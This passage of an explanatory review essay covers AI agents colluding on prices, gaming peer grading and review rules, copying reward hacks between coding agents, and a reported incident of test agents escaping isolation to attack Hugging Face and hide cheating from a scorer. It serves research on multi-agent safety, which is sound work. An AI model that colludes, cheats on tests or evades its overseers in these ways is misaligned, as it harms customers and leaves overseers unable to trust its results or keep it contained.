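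The researchers set each agent's patience by writing a value of δ into its instructions. Two agents with a δ of 0.95 charged 22% more than the competitive price, while two with a δ of 0 charged almost exactly the competitive price. When one agent had a δ of 0.95 and the other a δ of 0, they charged 10% more. By the condition above, a single seller with a δ of 0 should end collusion altogether, so the theory predicted the direction of the change but not its size. When one of two patient agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, the premium fell from 22% to 7%.

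Fish and colleagues tried a vaguer appeal to impatience in their market, telling GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at 1.69. The agents wrote about price wars more often than before, perhaps because the instruction had drawn their attention to the future.

Economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues report premiums of 36% for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But they measure all of these against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With more sellers, the competitive price is lower and the monopoly price is higher. The demand formula gives the following benchmarks:

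| Sellers | Competitive price | Agents' price | Monopoly price | Agents' share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 26% |

The drop after three sellers is still there, but it is smaller than it appears from the premiums. Five sellers charged about 15% more than their competitive price, not 3%. The 15% may be an underestimate, because the five never settled on a price and it is based on the lowest price in the final round.

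Sellers may also buy software from different companies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which models ran them. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, four Claude agents averaged 0.79, four Gemini agents 0.72, four DeepSeek agents 0.24 and four GPT agents −0.15. Most markets that settled did so within 30 rounds, or about a month for a shop that sets prices daily.

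Mixing models did not reliably keep profits down. Profit averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 0.92, the highest profit of any combination, while one agent of each kind averaged only 0.02. Lee calls this drop significant, but it is not significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

In markets where the agents ran on different models, the Gemini agents tended to open with the highest price, and their rivals tended to settle on slightly lower prices. The Gemini agents did the most to keep prices up, but the Claude and DeepSeek agents earned more of the profit. A regulator that punished only the firm whose agent raised the price could therefore miss the firms that gained most.

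Lee also cites some evidence from a real market, a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The researchers had to infer from price movements which stations had adopted the software, and it predated today's language-model agents.

### Vending machines that can email each other

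The sellers in these simulations could communicate only through their prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, run by the AI safety-testing company Andon Labs, AI models operate competing vending machines at the same location and can write to each other. In one contest in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 traded for a simulated year and emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

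According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three models were paying $1.50 for a drink when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

If customers always buy the cheapest drink and split evenly when prices are equal, each seller in the agreement makes 65 cents on a third of all sales, or about 22 cents for every drink sold in the market. By charging a cent less, Sol would make 64 cents on every drink sold. If open competition would leave no profit, the agreement holds only if δ is at least 0.66. It is even harder to keep near the end of the simulated year, when there is little future profit to lose.

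TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. The broken truces show that these cartels are unstable, but customers were still paying $2.14, almost the full cartel price.

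Newer models do not consistently collude less. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that its successor, Opus 4.8, formed cartels less than previous models. But the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high.

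### What counts as collusion

The emails in the Arena contain agreements in the ordinary sense of the word. High prices are harder to classify when the sellers exchange no messages. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as learning algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without being designed to. A narrower definition also requires the sellers to deter each other from cutting prices. Antitrust law generally looks for an agreement, which neither definition requires.

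Some critics of the Q-learning experiments argue that the programs charged high prices because they had stopped experimenting too soon. In Lee's markets, some high prices clearly benefited nobody. In 14 of 20 runs, the GPT agents' prices drifted far above the monopoly price, and the agents lost many of their customers. In 4 of 20 runs, the Gemini agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although any of them could have earned more by cutting its price.

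Even Claude's profitable markets don't clearly show collusion. After round 30, Claude agents across all of Lee's markets responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only 18% of the time. Sellers can also end up with similar high prices just by imitating one another, without any agreement or threat.

Keppo and colleagues reply that a high price harms customers whatever process led to it. That is a good reason to measure prices instead of guessing at intentions. But a designer who wants to lower prices needs to know why they are high. Hiding rivals' prices should weaken deterrence, but it will not help an agent that has never discovered that a lower price would earn it more. A more capable agent might discover this, although GPT-5.2's high prices are a reason not to count on it.

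### Paying graders for agreement

Independent review, like competition, can make agents keep each other in check. A designer who can't judge a piece of work might ask two agents to grade it and reward them when their grades match, on the theory that honest graders are most likely to agree on the truth.

Suppose two graders mark essays as pass or fail, and half of the essays deserve to pass. Each grader is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both grade honestly, they agree 68% of the time, because both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. If both pass every essay without reading it, they agree 100% of the time.

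Honest grading is an equilibrium here, because a grader who passed everything would match an honest partner only half the time. But passing everything is also an equilibrium, and it earns a higher reward for less work. When most essays are good, honest grading may not be an equilibrium. If 90% of the essays deserve to pass, an honest grader passes 74% of them. A partner who passes everything then matches that grader 74% of the time, compared with 68% if it graded honestly.

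In 2013 the computer scientists Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a way to remove this gain. The designer rewards A and B when their grades for the same essay match, but subtracts from the reward when A's grade for an essay that only A marked matches B's grade for an essay that only B marked. Grades for different essays can match only by chance or because the graders share habits. The last row of the table comes from a later criticism of such schemes.

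| What both graders do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on unrelated essays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade honestly | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Pass only the longer half | 100% | 50% | 50 |

Passing every essay now earns nothing. Honest grading still earns more when 90% of the essays are good, but its score falls to about 6, which may be too little to justify the effort of reading them.

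The scheme belongs to a family called peer prediction, which scores each report against other people's reports because the truth is unavailable. It assumes that each grader marks several similar essays without knowing which ones the designer will use for which comparison. It also assumes that graders are right more often than not, that their errors are independent, and that each grader treats all essays the same way. Two graders who both swap "pass" and "fail" would earn 18, the same as honest graders, but they have no particular reason to do that.

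The computer scientists Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown pointed out a more serious problem in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016). Graders can coordinate on something that is easy to observe and varies from essay to essay, such as length. If half the essays are long and both graders pass only those, they always agree when grading the same essay but only half the time when grading unrelated ones. This earns them a score of 50, compared with 18 for honest grading. Gao and colleagues show that peer prediction cannot avoid this problem when graders can coordinate on such signals.

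They recommend having a trusted evaluator mark a random sample of the essays. Graders earn a reward for matching the trusted grade on those essays and a fixed payment for the rest. Each grader's pay then doesn't depend on the other graders, so they gain nothing by coordinating. In the first example, careful reading raises the chance of matching a correct trusted grade from 50% to 80%. If the evaluator checks one essay in five and a match pays 1, careful reading raises a grader's expected pay by 0.06 per essay.

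But spot checks don't remove the temptation to pass every essay. If 90% of the essays are good, a grader who passes them all without reading matches the trusted grade 90% of the time, while an honest grader matches it only 80% of the time. The designer would need to give a larger reward for correctly failing a bad essay, or spot-check equal numbers of good and bad essays.

The assumption that errors are independent is also less plausible for language models, because two copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If all their mistakes were identical, two copies that were right only 80% of the time would score 50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule without intending to collude.

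Even so, a related rule has shown promise in training. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen had a small model predict one model's answer with and without seeing another model's answer. They rewarded that other model based on how much its answer helped the prediction. Training with this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when the researchers trained it to mislead. This is evidence that peer prediction can reward honesty, but it doesn't address Gao and colleagues' objection that graders can settle on a low-effort signal together.

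### Reviewers that learn to approve

*Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when two language-model agents repeatedly review each other's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same set-up to look for a remedy.

Each run has ten episodes. In each one, both agents complete their own task, such as analysing code or searching for data. They then exchange messages and decide whether to accept or reject each other's work. A rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete work log. But the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only about 1,000, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the actual quality of the work, and they write private notes that they can consult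 later.

This feedback rewards agents for breaking the rule. A verdict that matches the quality of the work earns 10 points, and in Luo and colleagues' runs the work was correct about 87% of the time. An agent that accepts without the log therefore earns 8.7 points per verdict on average, while one that follows the rule earns 1.3. Because most of the work is good, scoring verdicts against the truth rewards blind approval even if the reviewers don't agree with each other.

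Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and in 93.6% of runs the agents started to accept without the log. On ten of the task sequences, the share of episodes where both agents did this ranged from 14% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 85% for its Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at the tasks, but both of its agents accepted without the log in 82% of episodes.

The agents rejected at first, then learned that the verdict had been wrong and began to write notes reinterpreting the rule. One agent told itself not to "automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Among agents built on the Chinese model Qwen3.6 that were still rejecting, 64% accepted in the episode after writing such a note, compared with 11% after other notes. According to Luo and colleagues, Shi's team found that restricting the agents' memory reduced the problem, but memory also makes agents useful for long jobs.

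Both papers call this collusion, although the agents may not be cooperating. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with one trained to follow the rule, which made it reject almost everything. The untrained agent still accepted without the log 69.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained, a difference small enough to be chance. Each agent seems to learn the shortcut from its own feedback rather than by trading approvals with its partner. The result is equally bad for a firm that relies on the review, but stopping the reviewers from making deals would not fix it.

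### Rewarding the evidence

A designer could add a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Luo and colleagues calculate that, if the work is correct 87% of the time, the added penalty would have to be over 11 points before blind rejection earned more than blind acceptance. The better the agents are at their tasks, the larger this penalty has to be.

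Luo and colleagues instead trained agents with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work incorrect | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better, however good the partner's work usually is. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with this reward on 192 runs of six episodes each, but left the feedback the agents saw during the game unchanged. In ten-episode tests with new task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Because the trained agents rejected more, they were told more often that a rejection was wrong, but they rarely acted on that feedback.

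They also solved 86.5% of their own tasks, almost the same as the 87.0% before training. This depended on a separate reward for getting their own tasks right. In a comparison early in training, agents without that reward solved 80.8% of tasks and agents with it solved 86.7%. The same network does the tasks and the reviewing, so training it only to review made it worse at solving tasks.

The trained agents had not learned to reject everything. Luo and colleagues tested them in a version of the game where the log could be sent. After receiving the complete log, they accepted 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for untrained agents. The share of verdicts that accepted correct work on the basis of a complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, while the share that accepted any work, correct or not, without a complete log fell from 47.5% to 33.0%. In many of these remaining cases, the log had arrived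 nearly complete or in a slightly different format.

Luo and colleagues report that their 27-billion-parameter model now colludes less than any of the ten models in Shi's tests. The comparison somewhat favors their model, because none of those ten had trained in this environment. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit, but they tested only one model, on ten sequences with the same kinds of task. In the restricted game, following the rule also means rejecting the 87% of work that is correct. A firm in that position would do better to raise the message limit than to train more obedient reviewers.

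The new reward also has a loophole, because it depends on the log arriving and not on anyone reading it. If 87% of the work is correct, an agent that waits for the log and then accepts without reading it earns an average of 0.74 per verdict, while a perfect reviewer earns 1. Reading the log therefore increases the reward, whereas following the rule in the original game did not. But the gain shrinks as the partner's work improves, and a reviewer might skip the reading if the time it took were deducted from its reward.

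## How gaming spreads from one agent to others

The reviewers in the last section each seem to have learned their shortcut from their own feedback, but agents can also learn shortcuts from each other's work. Suppose several coding agents share a record of finished work, and an automatic check accepts any code that passes a set of tests. One agent finds a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, and its accepted code goes into the record. The next agent to open the record finds a method that passes the tests, with a label suggesting that it is allowed. If that agent copies the method, the one after it will find two examples.

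Sellers who collude profit from each other's high prices, but one agent can copy another's cheat even when neither benefits from the other's cheating. The agent that cheated first may have no indication that anyone will read its code.

Two preprints from 2026 test whether gaming spreads from one agent to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents copy their teammates' cheats, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Duke University trained small models to cheat and measured how often the cheating spread to other models. Both papers cover only programming tasks.

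### How the first cheat arises

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Its expected answer was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, but it could not pass.

The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

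Vaid then put Luna agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round. In the first round, 33% of them cheated, although the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Being in a team therefore made little difference. An accurate description of the metric was enough to make many agents pursue it, despite an explicit rule against doing so.

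### After one accepted cheat

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of copying, because live teammates had written the record. Some problems may tempt agents to cheat more than others, which would make both the teammates and the agent reading their work more likely to cheat.

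In a later experiment, Vaid avoided this by planting the record and varying only the number of accepted cheats in it:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The effect is still large. Luna's increase is smaller, from 44% to 96% instead of 4% to 94%, but GPT-4.1 went from rarely cheating to usually cheating after seeing one example. Vaid found the same pattern in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open models.

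Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. So cheats don't inevitably spread between agents that share work. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and the experiments cannot show what in its training made the difference.

### Method or permission?

An accepted cheat could influence the next agent by showing it how to pass or by suggesting that passing this way is allowed. In their written reasoning, agents often said the cheat seemed to be allowed. One wrote, "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision, so Vaid also changed the rest of the record while keeping the cheat the same.

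Luna agents copied the cheat more often when the record showed it had been accepted, but most copied it even without that information. With the full record, 81 of 84 agents copied it. When only the "accepted" labels were missing, 74 did, and when only the sentence explaining acceptance was missing, 68 did. When Vaid removed both, 54 still cheated. Agents could run the visible tests themselves, so they didn't need a label to find out that the method worked. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%.

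Catching a cheat may therefore not stop other agents from copying it if it stays in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A new agent then saw each cheat with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of the 172 new agents (34%) cheated. Vaid concludes that rejection gives only partial protection, but some of these agents might have cheated anyway. The experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, and about the same share of agents cheated with an empty record in the first team experiment. Better evidence comes from the experiments that changed only the label, in which most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected.

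An obvious remedy is to delete rejected cheats from the record, so that agents see neither the method nor the rejection. Vaid proposes testing this but did not do so.

Cheating also carried over to new problems, but mostly within a single conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation between tasks might therefore remove much of the effect, but the agent would lose any useful context it had built up.

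### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see whether one cheat could spread through a large organisation. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code.

Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

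Most of the cheating in that first round cannot have been copying, because 11% of the 191 agents that were not planted is about 21 agents, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Vaid noticed that some agents had cheated before any neighbour did, and tested whether seeing honest teammates fail could encourage cheating. It apparently can, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of the agents in teams of the same size with an empty record.

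All 3,055 agents given the networks' second problem followed the rule, although a planted agent cheated there too. They were a third of the agents in the experiment, and Vaid does not explain why they behaved differently. The evidence for spread through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem.

### Warnings from honest agents

Honest agents can also influence their teammates. Vaid had an honest agent post a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. A message from the cheater recommending its own method made no difference.

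Warnings reduced cheating much less once the check had accepted the cheat. With the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% did when it was accepted. An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code, also barely helped, and 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat. That record also contained an accepted cheat, so acceptance may explain the weak result more than the note's position does.

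Warnings from honest agents may come too late. An automatic check can accept code in seconds, and an honest agent may not see the cheat until afterwards. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Hidden tests would help only if they are correct and agents cannot find out what they check.

The person running the system can also reduce copying by admitting the fault. When the record included a note that the test was known to be faulty, copying roughly halved for GPT-4.1 (from 86% to 44%) and Terra (from 61% to 32%). Luna still copied 81% of the time, down from 95%. But someone has to find the fault before they can admit it, and at that point it would be better to fix the test.

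### Small models that teach large ones to cheat

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, but Hu and colleagues wanted to start with models that had learned to cheat through training. They gave small open models documents describing the testing environment, then rewarded them for passing a check with known weaknesses. The models learned to exploit the weaknesses instead of solving the problems. Hu and colleagues counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak check and failed a stricter one. They inspected 400 such submissions by hand and agreed that all of them were cheats.

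Fourteen other models then saw submissions from one of these cheating models that had passed, and were asked to solve a new problem. The examples came from other tasks, so a model could copy the trick but not the answer. The table gives the results for the eight most affected models, each shown ten examples. The two tricks came from different small models. The last column covers only problems where the agent failed at first, learned that it had failed and could try again.

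| Model | Trick A, one attempt | Trick B, one attempt | Trick A, retries after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 1.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
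| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |

The other six models, all open, cheated in fewer than 1% of single attempts. Hu and colleagues caution that a low rate may mean a model could not use the trick, rather than that it refused to. They think trick A spread further because it looked like ordinary supporting code, whereas trick B seemed unrelated to the problem.

The cheating could also spread through plans written in plain language. Hu and colleagues had a small cheating model plan the work and another model write the code. When the planner was the model trick A came from, all 13 coding models they tested cheated on some problems. Llama-3.3-70B, which had never copied trick A from code in a single attempt, cheated on 40.9% of problems when the planner could revise its advice after each failure. With an honest planner, almost no model cheated.

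### When gaming grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues next removed the original cheater. They ran chains of six agents using the same model, in which each agent saw passing work only from the agent before it. Across all tasks, honest solutions tended to dilute the cheats. On hard tasks, which the model normally solved no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some of the Gemini 3.1 Pro chains.

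Their theorem gives a condition for growth. Let *x* be the share of cheats in the passing work that one agent hands on. The next agent sees *k* of these submissions, drawn at random. Let *θ₁* be the chance that it produces a passing cheat after seeing exactly one, and *u₀* the chance that it passes without cheating after seeing none. When cheats are rare, their share in the next agent's passing work is about *Rx*, where:

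*R = kθ₁/u₀*

*R* works like the reproduction number of a disease. A small share of cheats grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose 1% of passing work is cheats, each agent sees five examples of passing work, 15% of agents that see one cheat copy it, and half of all attempts succeed honestly. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 500 include a cheat among the five examples, and 75 of these lead to a new cheat. About 5,000 attempts succeed honestly. Cheats therefore make up about 1.5% of the next round's passing work, up from 1%, and *R* is 5 × 0.15/0.5 = 1.5. If the tasks were easier and 90% of attempts succeeded honestly, there would still be 75 new cheats, but there would be about 9,000 honest successes. *R* would be 0.83, and the cheating would slowly die out.

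The theorem assumes that agents cheat only after seeing an example and that their chance of copying an example stays the same. A value below 1 protects the group only while cheating is rare. If a larger share of agents cheat, cheating might still spread if seeing several examples makes agents much more likely to copy.

The chance of copying did change in Gemini's growing chains. Later agents added code comments justifying the trick, and these became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next. Hu and colleagues estimated *R* on Gemini 3.1 Pro's hard tasks as 3.40 when the cheats came with justifications and below 1 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 1.44 to 6.34, which is good evidence of growth but leaves its speed uncertain. The effect also appeared in other models. Qwen3-235B cheated 15.6% of the time after seeing trick B from the small model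 that first learned it, and 87.1% after seeing the version from the end of a Gemini chain.

Hu and colleagues also tested the claim about dilution by mixing extra honest solutions into the work that agents passed on. They calculated that cheating should stop growing once the extra solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew with no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and shrank at 53% and 69%. The added solutions did reduce the spread, but the 53% figure was not a fully independent prediction because they had estimated the chance of copying partly from the same kind of chain.

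In Vaid's experiments, no honest solution could pass the faulty test, so *u₀* was zero and the accepted work included no honest examples. The theorem doesn't apply when *u₀* is zero, but it helps explain why Vaid's rates were so high. A real software project with mostly sound tests would contain far more honest examples, and its faulty tests would cause the most trouble on tasks that agents couldn't pass honestly.

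### Cheats that win more work

A manager that assigns tasks by track record can help cheating spread even if it doesn't cheat. Hu and colleagues gave an AI manager four coding agents to choose from and showed it their past submissions and pass rates. Several of the models they tried as managers chose a cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent. This also happened when the manager had no information about cost or size. Each task that goes to the cheating agent adds to its record of passes and, if agents share their work, gives the others another example to copy.

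Asking one agent to combine several candidate solutions works better, as long as at least one honest candidate passes. In that case, fewer than 1% of the final solutions contained a cheat. When only the cheating candidate passed, Claude Opus 4.7 kept or wrote a cheat on 23.1% of problems with trick A and 42.7% with trick B. Most other models did this much less often.

### Reviewers that reject honest work

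Hu and colleagues also had agents review their own code before submitting it. Every model they tested cheated less often as a result, but most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers stopped most cheats, and several stopped nearly all. But most reviewers let more cheats through when they saw that the code had passed the automatic check, even though the cheats had gotten around that check.

The strictest reviewers also made mistakes. Even those that accepted almost no cheats rejected some genuine solutions, which Hu and colleagues confirmed by reading the code themselves. These rejections waste good work, and they can also undo part of the benefit of review. If a reviewer accepts a share *a_H* of cheats and *a_N* of other passing work, the growth factor becomes:

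*R × a_H/a_N*

In the example where *R* is 1.5, a reviewer that accepts 40% of cheats and 80% of honest work halves *R* to 0.75, so the cheating dies out. A stricter reviewer that accepts 10% of each lets through fewer cheats but leaves *R* at 1.5, because the next agent still sees the same proportion of them. A reviewer would have to accept cheats less than 29% as often as honest work to bring Gemini's estimated factor of 3.40 below 1.

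The calculation assumes that agents never see rejected work. Vaid's reviewer left rejected cheats in the shared record, which gave agents another way to learn them.

### Why the two papers rank models differently

In Vaid's experiments, the only Claude model tested never cheated, while the OpenAI models often did. In the single-attempt tests by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied trick A more often than any other model, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. The two papers tested different versions, so these results don't contradict each other. Opus 5, which came between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5, copied trick A much less than Opus 4.7 did, so later Claude models may have improved.

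The instructions also differed. Vaid prohibited cheating and gave agents an honest way to stop, while Hu and colleagues told the models being tested to solve the problem and did not mention cheating. A model that follows explicit rules closely could therefore do very well in Vaid's tests and still copy a trick when nobody has forbidden it.

Vaid's setup also differed in that agents could run the tests and see their honest code fail before they submitted anything. Hu and colleagues' single-attempt figures exclude this pressure. When they allowed retries, GPT-5.5 cheated on 24.9% of the problems it had first failed, and Opus 4.7 on 17.9%. That reverses the order of the two models, but both figures varied a lot between runs, and each model had first failed a different set of problems. It is too early to rank models in general by how easily they pick up cheating.

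### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to the benchmark's creators, about 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents, like those in Vaid's experiments, had no honest way to pass.

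*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. One agent with an impossible task set up a message board to ask for help, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents went on to join the attack.

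Within hours, the group had found a way to produce the proof for any task. But the agents believed that the scorer would also read a record of their actions and fail them for using the wrong method, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up this second check, so the agents could have collected their reward on the first day. Their false belief in the check changed their behaviour much as a real check would have, but it led them to hide the cheating instead of stopping it.

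After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their own tasks had no solution. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that some agents were looking for solutions to specific tasks or for resources the group could share. Early accounts gave a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the benchmark's answers. OpenAI described the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

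Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% quickly joined in, some perhaps only briefly. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". This rate is not comparable to the 94% that Vaid found after an accepted cheat, because the agents on the board were a small minority of those that OpenAI launched, and many had got there by looking for ways to cheat.

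Besides copying each other, the agents assigned each other work. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A purely self-interested agent would have left those risks to others and used the results. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose by volunteering, and told some agents that they had already spoiled their own chances of passing. That doesn't explain why the agents helped at all. A researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the origin of the behaviour was outside the investigation's scope.

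The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents, most of them extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the two models involved and often accepted the agents' view of events uncritically. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not query, so they couldn't test how often the same model would have attacked Hugging Face without the message board.

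OpenAI had some warning. The contents page of its technical report lists a May episode in which agents used the same internal system to communicate in unexpected ways. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

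## Harm to the whole system when each agent meets its own target

The agents in the last section did harm by cheating or by attacking a company. A group can also do harm when no agent cheats, every agent meets its target and every metric is accurate. This happened when two agents whose separate rewards put them in conflict drained a pool of API credits, but it can also happen when all the agents share a goal.

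### A threshold that no agent can see

Manheim gives a simple model of this under accidental steering, the first failure mode on his list. Several agents share a goal, and each controls one quantity, x, which is also its metric. The goal depends on the sum of these quantities, Σx, a constant, a, and a threshold, T:

*goal = a + Σx, if Σx is at most T*

*goal = a − Σx, if Σx is more than T*

For example, x could be the number of jobs an agent runs on a shared server. Each job does some good until the server crashes, and after that each one leaves damage to repair. Suppose a is 10, T is 100 and every agent runs 12 jobs.

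| Agents | Each agent's metric | Total | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| 8 | 12 | 96 | 106 |
| 9 | 12 | 108 | −98 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 | −110 |

If an engineer adds the agents one at a time, each of the first eight raises the goal by 12. The ninth behaves the same way as the others but lowers the goal by 204, and the engineer gets no warning beforehand.

Any one of the nine could prevent the crash by running 4 jobs instead of 12. The total would then be 100 and the goal 110, its highest possible value. But Manheim's agents cannot see each other's variables, so none knows that a cut is needed. Even an agent that knew the total would have to guess what the others were about to do. If all nine cut to 4, the total would fall to 36 and the goal to 46.

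One way to restrain an agent is satisficing, which means settling for a good enough result instead of the best one. Manheim thinks this can stop an agent from over-optimising by accident, but can't prevent failures that come from interactions between agents. In his model, for example, nine agents that could each run 50 jobs but settle for 12 still crash the server.

The model assumes a sudden drop without explaining it. Many real systems slow down before they fail, which gives engineers time to react. So the model shows that this kind of harm can happen even when agents aren't selfish and their work is measured correctly, but it doesn't show how common the harm is.

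### The $23 million book

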